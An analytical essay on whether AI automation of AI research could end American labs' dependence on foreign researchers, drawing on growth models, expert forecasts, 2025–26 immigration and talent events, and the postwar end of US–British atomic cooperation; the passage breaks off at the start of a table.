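The need for people could fall very quickly if better AI speeds up research, which then produces still better AI. Some researchers call the result an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues study a milder version, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the lab adds no staff or computing power.

One economic model uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure AI's abilities. Each year, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to about a third of what it was, while labs' research inputs have roughly tripled. A 1 percent increase in research effort therefore seems to make algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. For AI progress to sustain itself, that gain must raise research effort by at least 1 percent,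 or about 15 percent per point.

Anthropic's staff reported that by spring 2026 AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's best model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because labs need more than labour. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so the latest gains could be above the average.

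Tadepalli reaches a less clear result because he separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, which happened in 49 percent of the 200,000 random draws he made of his uncertain inputs. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are too noisy and come from before AI did much research.

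In his model, people always keep a few tasks that AI can't do, and whether those tasks limit research matters more for foreign researchers than the 49 percent. In about 80 percent of the draws, efficiency is the weaker of the two, and AI takes over the other tasks so quickly that the human ones stop holding up the work. In the long run, research then depends almost entirely on how much AI the lab can run. In the other 20 percent, the human tasks remain the bottleneck, and a lab with 30 percent fewer people ends up with 30 percent less research, however good its AI becomes.

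The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a way for the economy to relieve such shortages. Automated research raises output, and some of the extra money pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated along with just 5 percent of other sectors. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result is best read as very fast acceleration until something outside the model stops it.

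In a simulation, Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks didn't prevent AI progress from accelerating if AI took over tasks quickly enough. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't show when labs will stop needing researchers. Chip factories and power stations also take time to build. In an earlier essay, Forethought, a research organisation, estimated about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration, and about an 80 percent chance that chip production alone could.

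None of these models covers what happens if researchers leave. A lab's progress could accelerate with 1,000 researchers and still slow down badly with 500.

### Which need might end first

Labs depend on new graduates, senior researchers, and immigrants who have already settled in the country. These groups overlap, since many senior researchers are settled immigrants, but the need for them could end at different times. If the need for new arrivals ends first, the United States could restrict student visas and Optional Practical Training (OPT) with little loss while still relying heavily on immigrants who came years ago.

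The task model gives some support to this order. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding which experiments to run. Suppose each is half of a lab's work, and graduates do the engineering while senior researchers do the research. If AI then does 80 percent of the engineering and none of the research, graduates do 10 percent of all the work and senior researchers do 50 percent. Under Cobb–Douglas, losing 30 percent of the graduates would reduce output by 3.5 percent, compared with 16 percent for losing the same share of senior researchers.

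Evidence from people using AI is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People usually decided what to do, and Claude decided how. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so agents seem to increase the value of expertise. But these users came from many occupations, and few can have been frontier researchers.

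Hiring forecasts support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a panel questioned in November and December 2025, which included experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). At the 15 largest technology companies, people with no more than a year of experience made up 15 percent of new hires in 2019 and 2023 but only 7 percent by late 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7 percent until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10 percent. If either forecast is right, companies will need fewer beginners than they used to but will still hire some. Some panellists thought the economy might matter more than AI, and the question was not specific to frontier labs or foreign graduates.

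A lab that stops hiring graduates will eventually run out of senior researchers. The Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States in 2019 left at a rate of about 2.3 percent a year. If senior staff left at that rate and nobody replaced them, 11 percent would be gone after five years, which would reduce the output of the lab in the example by about 6 percent. After 20 years, 37 percent would be gone and output would be 21 percent lower. These estimates don't include retirements.

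Frontier labs are also growing too fast to rely on their existing staff. Their total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. A lab that doubles every year has hired half of its staff within the past 12 months. Many of these hires were already in the United States, at universities or other companies, but those employers can't keep supplying more researchers without recruiting newcomers themselves.

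Some new arrivals have led research abroad for years, and the best new graduates may have better ideas than most senior staff. The need for routine research engineers will probably end before the need for people with excellent judgement, wherever they live. A policy that kept out all newcomers would exclude people with excellent judgement as well as routine engineers.

The order could even be reversed if AI became better than people at choosing research directions. Senior researchers would then lose much of their advantage, while labs might still want inexpensive staff to check results or deal with problems that agents handle badly. Tadepalli notes that some forecasts of very rapid progress rely heavily on AI having superhuman research judgement. His model can't represent this properly because it treats doing a task better as the same as doing it more cheaply.

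Birthplace does not affect what a researcher can do, so a lab will need Meera for as long as it needs other senior people of her ability. But a country can stop depending on foreign researchers while it still needs some researchers. About 35 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States have an American first degree. If labs needed only a third as many people, that group could in principle fill every post. If the best people for those posts were foreign, labs would still lose something by doing without them, but much less than they would lose today.

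### Why labs might go on needing people

People may stay essential because somebody has to check what AI produces, and this checking has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Economists call this pattern a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When machines make some tasks very cheap, the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of the cost and increasingly limit the whole process.

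AI may take over much of the checking too. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025, about as good by mid-2026, and likely to be strictly better within the year. As code improves, each line needs less checking. Research conclusions are harder to check, since a program that runs perfectly can still answer the wrong question, and if a lab uses one AI model to check another, both may make the same mistake. This seems a good reason to expect labs to keep some experienced people for years, but not to expect them to need thousands.

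AI could take longer to replace researchers' judgement about what to try than their coding. An agent can practise writing code millions of times because a computer can test the result at once, but it gets far less practice at choosing a research programme that takes a year to succeed or fail. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve faster at narrow, easily checked tasks and perhaps to lag in vision and taste. If they are right, research progress could speed up for a while as AI works through the problems it is good at, then slow down until people solve the others.

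The United States might also want to keep researchers it no longer needs because a rival could use them. Suppose an American lab has automated 90 percent of its research and a foreign competitor with weaker AI has automated half. Each has 100 researchers, and 30 move from the American lab to the foreign one. Under Cobb–Douglas, the American lab loses 3.5 percent of its output and its competitor gains 14 percent. The researchers may also take secrets with them, which the formula leaves out.

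This reason would weaken as the competitor's AI improved. If the competitor had also automated 90 percent of its research, the 30 newcomers would add only about 3 percent. American labs could speed up that automation by selling access to their best models abroad. Keeping researchers away from a rival may therefore matter most while only one side has highly capable AI.

### Forecasts of full automation

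Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they cover different events. The most optimistic come from people close to the labs. OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it still expects people to supervise it. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly concluded that AI will soon carry out AI research from end to end. According to Cunningham and colleagues, he gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This is one well-informed person's judgement and doesn't show how widely experts disagree.

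METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey about faster AI progress instead of full automation (METR, 2025). The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. The question was defined using a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the economic value of different models, because no single benchmark could do that fairly.

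Surveys about AI in general give much later dates. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had presented work at leading AI conferences, conducted before AI agents could do much research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel that was asked in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100.

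| Forecast | When asked | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| METR, experts | 2025 | Effective computing power grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| METR, superforecasters | 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Conference authors, in PYMNTS | Autumn 2023 | Human-level AI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
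| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The dates around 2050 are poor forecasts of when labs will stop needing researchers. AI could automate its own development long before it outperforms lawyers, teachers and managers, because labs have a great deal of data on AI research and strong reasons to automate it first. These panels have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, though on a set of only 15 problems. By spring 2026, the institute's panellists had raised their expectations of AI's overall impact.

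Longer interviews help explain why people disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected agents to get better at coding and mathematics and then gradually become AI developers themselves. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier labs. Lab staff can see models and results that outsiders can't, but they also work among people who believe in rapid progress, and many own shares whose value depends on it.

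Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for their own use. If that happens, outsiders may not know how far automation has gone. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the current evidence as patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release. A government deciding how many foreign researchers it still needs would have to rely largely on the labs' own account. Labs that want more visas have a reason to play down how much they have automated.

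## Whether needing foreign researchers restrains a leading state

If AI took over their work, foreign researchers would lose whatever influence they now have over how the United States behaves. Political theory gives good reasons to expect a country to be careful with people it can't replace. In 2025 and 2026, though, researchers influenced the companies that employ them much more than they influenced the government, and their home countries gained little from having so many citizens in American labs.

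### Power over a country that needs you

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country power over any partner that would lose more if the trade stopped. His main example was Nazi Germany. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports but got less than 2 percent of its own imports from Bulgaria, so only Germany could threaten to stop trading.

About 65 percent of the United States' leading AI researchers came from abroad, compared with 2 or 3 percent of China's, but these shares can mislead as a measure of dependence. In *Power and interdependence*, Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish a country's sensitivity, the harm it suffers before it has changed its policies, from its vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adjusted. If two countries each import 35 percent of their oil but only one can switch to domestic supplies at a moderate price, the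 other is much more vulnerable. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye thought even that showed little about its vulnerability until someone worked out how much money and time substitutes would take.

They apply the same test to scholars. When Sweden criticised the Vietnam War, the United States could have cut off cultural contacts in response. How much that would have hurt Sweden depended partly on whether it could attract exchange professors from elsewhere.

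American labs would be very sensitive to a sudden loss of foreign researchers, but their vulnerability depends on how soon other people or AI could do the work. Researchers could therefore lose their bargaining power well before they lost their jobs. A lab might still employ 600 foreign researchers because they were useful, but if it could replace them with AI within a few months, threatening to leave would no longer give them much leverage.

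### Promises that outlast the need

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* that trade promotes peace while states expect it to continue, but can lead to war when they expect to lose it. Japan, for example, attacked the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil. In *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), Snyder reviews the long dispute that Copeland hoped to settle. Liberals think trade prevents war by making war more expensive, while realists think trade makes states vulnerable and gives them a reason to seize what they need. Snyder finds considerable evidence for both views.

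Gartzke, another political scientist, objects that Copeland's distinction between present and future trade makes no real difference, because the loss a state expects restrains it in either case. Under either view, a government that expects to need foreign researchers until 2050 has a reason to build a good reputation among today's students. If it expects to stop needing them in 2030, most of that reputation would come too late to be useful.

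This creates a commitment problem, in which a state can't make a believable promise because it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is destructive and there is usually a settlement both would prefer. His two main answers were that states have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength, and that they sometimes can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

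Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how an expected change in power can prevent a bargain. A weak state can appease a stronger one by promising it a share of future benefits. But if the weak state is about to become much stronger, it will later want to break that promise. Its opponent can foresee this, so it uses its power before losing it.

Suppose a foreign government could gain ten units of benefit by bringing its researchers home this year. The United States offers it two units a year of better treatment for ten years if it lets them stay. Both would prefer that deal if the researchers' work was worth more than 20 units to the United States. But if AI will replace the researchers after three years, the foreign government can count on only six units, so it brings them home. The United States can't solve the problem by providing all the benefits up front, because it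 can't deliver ten years of better treatment in a single year.

The government could instead give researchers something now that is hard to take back. A green card issued this year is worth more to a researcher who distrusts it than a promise of generous rules in 2035. American law makes this hardest for researchers born in China and India, the two largest groups, because they wait longest for green cards.

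The problem is also worse for newcomers than for people who have already settled. Meera, the invented researcher from Pune, got her green card 13 years after she arrived and became a citizen after 18. Suppose the United States treats researchers well only while it needs them, and the need has the same chance of ending each year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to outperform most professionals by 2050, which implies a chance of roughly 3 percent a year. Good treatment would then have about a 67 percent chance of lasting until her green card and a 58 percent chance of lasting until her citizenship. Jack Clark gives a 60 percent chance that AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028, or about 30 percent a year. At that rate, good treatment would have only about a 1 percent chance of lasting until her green card.

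These forecasts are about different events, neither of which would necessarily end the need for foreign researchers. Courts and voters might also protect Meera after the labs stopped needing her. But the example shows how much the same promise's value depends on when people expect automation to arrive.

Foreign governments may also be unable to tell when American labs have automated research. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies the theory of commitment problems to AI rivalry, points out that satellites can help estimate how much computing power a rival has, but not what its AI can do. Judging a rival's AI will get harder if labs keep their best models to themselves for longer. A government that can't see how far American labs have automated research might stop trusting the United States too early or too late.

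Hirschman, Keohane, Nye, Fearon and Powell wrote about trade and war, not AI researchers. Extending their theories to automated research is an inference, and most published arguments about talent don't make it. Metz and Tan, for example, quote Matt Sheehan and Helen Toner, two analysts of Chinese AI policy, on how much the United States would lose by driving Chinese researchers away. In that article, neither discusses how the argument would change if AI could do the researchers' work.

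### Why researchers are not like oil

The Indian government can't stop Meera from working in San Francisco the way an oil exporter can stop selling its oil, because she already lives there and makes her own decisions. She may also not want to help her home government, and some researchers emigrated partly to get away from theirs.

Keohane and Nye saw a similar limit in American grain sales to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The United States had better alternatives than the Soviet Union, so it could use the sales in bargaining. But this worked only while the government, rather than interest groups that wanted more trade, controlled the policy. A home government has even less control over its emigrants, who lose their jobs if they go along with its threat.

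Researchers have their own reason to want good treatment, but each of them needs the United States far more than it needs any one of them. A researcher who leaves in protest may give up a very high salary and the computing power needed for their work, while American AI research continues almost as before. If 5,000 researchers left together, the country would be in serious trouble, so their power depends on whether many of them act at about the same time.

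Foreign researchers might restrain a leading state without organising, if many of them separately decided to leave or not to come. A home government could also keep its citizens from leaving, or researchers inside the labs could jointly pressure their employers. All three happened to some extent in 2025 and 2026.

### People who leave or never come

The best-documented departure over national loyalties is that of Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on its Claude models, and resigned on September 19, 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao attributed about 40 percent of his decision to the company's "anti-china statements", particularly a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He couldn't explain most of the other 60 percent because it involved internal information.

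Ten days later he joined Google DeepMind, where he was still working on the Gemini models in June 2026, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026). The profile distinguishes him from another Yao Shunyu, who works at the Chinese company Tencent. People who confuse the two might conclude that a leading researcher had returned to China because of Anthropic's statements.

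Yao's case shows that an American company can lose a researcher over how it talks about China. It doesn't show a loss to the United States, since he moved to another lab in the same country. He thought that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement, and he still recommended the company to physicists starting out in AI. If most of his colleagues did disagree, few seem to have left over it, and Anthropic has continued to accuse Chinese labs of copying its models.

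Competition between American labs makes such protests easier for the researcher and less damaging to the country. Yao could object to Anthropic's view of China without having to leave America. If all the leading labs had said the same thing, he would have had to choose between staying quiet and leaving frontier research in the United States, and his decision would have been better evidence of how much goodwill matters.

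People who never come are much harder to identify. New international enrolment at American universities fell 17 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, but nobody knows how many of the missing students would have become AI researchers. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who expects students and mid-career engineers to find it harder to cross borders, while elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to do so.

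If Li is right, the government could feel little pressure to change its behaviour for years. The famous researchers whose departures would make the news would still be moving freely. The students who stayed away would have finished their doctorates around 2031, and by then the labs might need fewer such graduates.

### China's limits on leaving

The Chinese government has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. By September it had told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. Officials plan to extend the restrictions to more people.

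On September 15, China also introduced general rules that allow exit bans on people who endanger its industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes them as a power to keep engineers, founders and specialists in the country. They also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, according to a Kyodo report carried by RYT9 (*จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*), though it was unclear how officials would enforce the rules.

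China can therefore withhold researchers, but mainly those still in China. According to the Bloomberg report, a considerable share of its elite AI specialists rose to prominence after ChatGPT's release, mostly at Chinese technology giants or private startups. American labs might have liked to recruit some of them. But most of the Chinese researchers in American labs seem to have come as students, and none of these reports describes a limit on ordinary students going abroad.

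The rules also seem meant to stop technology from leaking out, not to win concessions from Washington. Officials grew more worried after Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for $2 billion, a deal the Chinese government eventually forced Meta to undo. To use its researchers as leverage, Beijing would have to offer to let them go in return for something, such as access to American chips, and no such offer appears in these reports.

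China's exit limits could help American labs. InternetUA's summary suggests ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they are important enough for the government to stop them. Researchers already in the United States may also become more reluctant to return. Wei, the invented researcher from Nanjing, might hesitate to visit his parents if he thought Chinese officials could treat his AI knowledge as a matter of national security. He would also be less likely to take a job in China for a few years if he might not be able to leave.

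Chinese organisations have had more success in withholding papers than people. NeurIPS, the AI conference, had restricted submissions from researchers at any institution under American sanctions. It reversed the policy after China's largest technology federation announced a boycott, according to *China's showdown with NeurIPS conference*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Researchers working in China make up 41 percent of the conference's leading authors, so a full boycott would have badly damaged it. The threat was credible because these authors live in China and depend on Chinese institutions for jobs and promotion, but the federation has no such leverage over a Chinese engineer at OpenAI.

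The boycott worked against a conference, which was easier to pressure than the American government because it wanted papers from everywhere. The dispute was also about who could publish, and publishing matters less and less to frontier labs. Joint research might give China somewhat more influence. By one count that Metz and Tan cite, Americans and Chinese have worked together on AI research more often since 2018 than people from any other two countries. China could stop much of that cooperation without bringing emigrants home, but it would lose the benefits too.

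### What staff can make a lab do

Researchers already in the labs had the clearest successes of 2026, though not on immigration. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers was shaping company policy because the labs couldn't easily replace them. One OpenAI investor told her that the heads of AI companies had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best people. This is almost exactly the argument that needing foreign researchers restrains a leading state, applied to companies.

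At OpenAI, the dispute was largely about politics. The company's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported state laws on AI safety. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that the OpenAI employees who donated most had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Brockman later dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to trace the pressure on him.

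Researchers and other staff also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill requiring independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said its positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Safety incidents had also made some regulation look inevitable, which gave executives another reason to change course. It is hard to say how much the staff achieved, but Brockman's reversal is difficult to explain without them.

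A researcher's resignation can attract attention even when the lab can replace them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He gave up a lot of money, which made it hard to accuse him of acting out of self-interest. His resignation post was viewed more than 115 million times within days, and several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns.

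The labs' patience with their staff also has limits. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three had accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, many of whom thought AI was becoming powerful much faster than people were learning to control it. So the campaigns had changed some of the labs' political positions but had not resolved the staff's main worry.

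A lab has to listen to an engineer it can't replace, whether or not she is foreign. Foreign staff may be less able to protest, because someone on an H-1B who is fired may have to leave the country. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition on "pacing the frontier", but the reports don't include how many of them were on visas.

The campaigns matter for how the United States might use AI against other countries. After Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of Claude, researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi. A government that depends on AI researchers may therefore have to accept some limits on what it does with their work. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, though a White House official praised the company as a partner.

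Research automation would weaken this kind of influence whatever the researchers' nationality, and so remove a restraint on the government. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers refuse to work on a military project. The lab has to negotiate if it needs all 1,000, but if AI lets it manage with 200, it can keep only those who don't object.

### Why the United States tightened its rules anyway

The American record since January 2025 is the best evidence against the idea that dependence restrains a country. The government made it harder for foreigners to study, work and settle in the United States while about two-thirds of the country's leading AI researchers came from abroad. In June 2026 it also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's newest models. Dependence on this scale didn't prevent these measures, so ending it might change very little.

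One explanation is that officials didn't expect to lose anything. Gartzke writes that "a failure to anticipate opportunity costs makes them irrelevant", meaning that a loss can't restrain a government that doesn't foresee it. Officials wrote most of the rules with ordinary visa workers or border security in mind, and the effects on frontier labs may not appear until the 2030s. Also, 87 of the 100 leading Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019 had stayed through years of suspicion. An official who knew that could reasonably conclude that researchers would tolerate much more.

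In his 1978 article *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his own early work for paying too little attention to how countries escape from dependence. He thought the dependent country usually cares more about the relationship and so works harder to change it. The pattern is different with AI talent. China watches its leading engineers so closely that it controls their families' holidays, while the United States, which depends on foreigners far more, set its immigration rules without making AI talent a priority.

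Supporters of the argument can reply that the United States would have gone further if it had not needed foreign researchers. Courts blocked two of the largest measures, companies lobbied against the new fees, and most voters in both parties favour skilled immigration. The government also exempted foreign graduates already in the country from the $100,000 H-1B fee, and it let Anthropic's foreign staff use one of the restricted models again after two weeks.

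Automation would not end all these kinds of resistance. The judges who ruled against the H-1B fee did so on legal grounds, so they would presumably rule the same way if no lab needed another foreign researcher. Companies, however, lobby to get workers they need. If AI did the work, Anthropic and Google would have much less reason to oppose a fee on H-1B petitions, though hospitals and universities would still object. Voters fall between judges and companies, because some want skilled immigrants to help the economy and others think immigration is good or fair in itself.

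The exceptions are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. The government may have exempted graduates already in the country because it wanted to keep talented people, or because its legal power to restrict entry was easier to defend for workers abroad. Nobody outside the government knows what it would have done if the labs had not needed these workers, so the exceptions also can't show that dependence had no effect.

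A country can also treat immigrants well while treating their home country harshly. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow down Chinese AI. Chinese-origin researchers made up nearly 40 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions that year. The restrictions angered the Chinese government, but Chinese researchers did not leave the United States en masse. Most seem to have seen their own prospects as separate from relations between the two governments, or at least to have thought they would lose too much by leaving.

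This is strong evidence against the claim that needing Chinese researchers makes Washington gentler towards China. The narrower claim, that it makes the United States treat the researchers themselves better, has somewhat more support. Labs have fought for them, and the government has sometimes accommodated them. But the law has probably done more to protect foreign researchers than the country's need for them has.

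### When dependence leads to suspicion

Relying on people from a rival country could also make a government harsher. Realists regard dependence as a weakness that states try to escape, especially when the supplier is an adversary and substitutes are hard to find. American labs' reliance on Chinese researchers fits that description well. The more of them a lab employs, the more people with access to its secrets have relatives whom Beijing could threaten.

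Metz and Tan report that many people in Silicon Valley fear that Chinese nationals will steal secrets for their government. To show that these fears have some basis, they describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. They don't connect the hacker with China or with anyone on OpenAI's staff, so the case shows that labs are vulnerable to theft, not that Chinese employees are responsible. Sheehan thinks the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk.

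General opposition to immigration explains most of the American measures better than fear of China does. Rules driven by suspicion of a rival would be hardest on Chinese researchers and easier on Indians and Canadians. But the fees, the end of open-ended student stays and the changes to the H-1B lottery apply to every country, and the June order treated British and Chinese engineers the same. A few rules do single out Chinese researchers, such as the 2020 proclamation on graduate students with ties to certain Chinese institutions, which applies only to citizens of China.

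Suspicion could still become more important as AI systems become more powerful and their weights more valuable to steal. It also gives the government and the labs a reason to automate research sooner, since an AI agent has no family in China who could be used to pressure it. If automation meant that only 50 people at a lab needed access to its most sensitive work, officials might stop worrying about the thousands of Chinese researchers outside that group who would like to study or work in the United States. But they could also exclude every Chinese national from those 50 jobs with almost no harm to the lab, whereas today the lab would lose some of its best people.

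## States that used foreign scientists and then stopped needing them

No country has yet replaced its foreign researchers with AI, but governments have stopped needing foreign scientists for other reasons. In 1944 the United States agreed to keep sharing atomic research with Britain after the war, but by early 1946 it had largely stopped. The Soviet Union took German specialists by force in 1946, learned what it could from them and later sent them home. The United States drove out Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, while he was still useful. The British case supports the idea that a state treats foreigners well only while it needs them, but the German and Qian cases fit it less well.

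### What Britain supplied, and what Roosevelt promised

In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, not the tons physicists had assumed. Lee (2022) writes in *Crucial?* that their memorandum gave Britain more influence in discussions with the Americans. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its findings helped push the United States into serious work on one. Britain was ahead then and didn't take up an American offer to combine the two projects. A year later the American project was far larger, and the minister in charge of the British one warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset".

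In December 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb programme, argued for cutting the British off. According to *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012), he thought the only reason to share secrets with an ally was to help win the war. Britain wasn't producing material for a bomb, so he saw no point in telling it how to. He thought it would be a nuisance if Canada withheld heavy water, which some reactors need, and more serious if it withheld uranium ore.

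Roosevelt agreed to restrict what the British could see. Britain then stopped sending scientists and information, and the Americans stopped sharing anything. The break came too soon, since by March 1943 Conant himself thought that James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and several other British scientists could help enough to justify showing them weapon designs. It also did some damage, because by the time cooperation resumed, the engineers building one of the American uranium plants were too far along to adopt British proposals that required major changes.

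Roosevelt and Churchill ended the break with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). It provided for "full and effective interchange" of research between people working on the same parts of the project. It limited exchange about the design and running of large plants to what would help finish the bomb quickly, and it let the American president decide how to divide any commercial benefits after the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it.

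Britain had traded a shrinking advantage for a promise about the future, which is risky when nothing binds the other side to keep it. In the meantime, it sent some of its best physicists. Four members of the British mission led groups at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Hans Bethe, who ran its theoretical division, called their help "absolutely essential" to the division's work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought British help useful but not vital. According to the project's official history, which Lee quotes, Britain's technical and engineering contribution was "practically nil".

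Bethe and Groves could both have been right. The British at Los Alamos mattered a great deal to the physics of the bomb, but they were a few dozen people in a project that employed more than 100,000. Most of those employees built and ran plants, and the British mattered very little to that work.

### What changed when the war ended

In November 1945 Harry Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain asked for American know-how to build its own plants, but Truman refused in April 1946. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs, reprints part of his reply. He said nobody had told him that the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build a British plant, and that he wouldn't have signed it if they had. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, answered that Britain had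 joined the American project believing that the Americans would share what they learned.

On August 1, 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It ended technical cooperation with every foreign country, including Britain. British scientists lost access even to papers they had just written, and the last British government employee left Los Alamos in April 1947. Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a complaint from the British diplomat Roger Makins that Britons couldn't join even unclassified research at the University of California because others there were doing classified research.

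Truman's reading of the Quebec Agreement was reasonable, since the agreement never promised plant designs after the war. His refusal is much harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park agreement. Douglas, the American ambassador in London, reported in 1947 that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told him of a feeling in Britain that the United States had kept to neither agreement. But the Hyde Park agreement was a secret paper between Roosevelt, who had since died, and Churchill, who had lost office. American officials couldn't find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it with a naval aide's papers because the code name for the bomb project, "Tube Alloys", sounded like naval equipment.

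### When the Americans needed Britain again

The United States became more cooperative with Britain when it ran short of uranium. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. Britain piled up far more than it could use, while the American programme didn't have enough. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, wrote in *British Plutonium Production* that the United States had let its close relationship with Britain and Canada lapse from the winter of 1945–46, and reopened negotiations when its supply of raw materials became a serious problem.

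Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, lists the American aims in those talks, which included obtaining Britain's stockpile and a satisfactory share of ore from the Belgian Congo. Under the January 1948 deal, the United States received most of the available ore, and Britain received information in nine agreed areas, though less than it wanted.

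| Period | What American officials wanted from Britain | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
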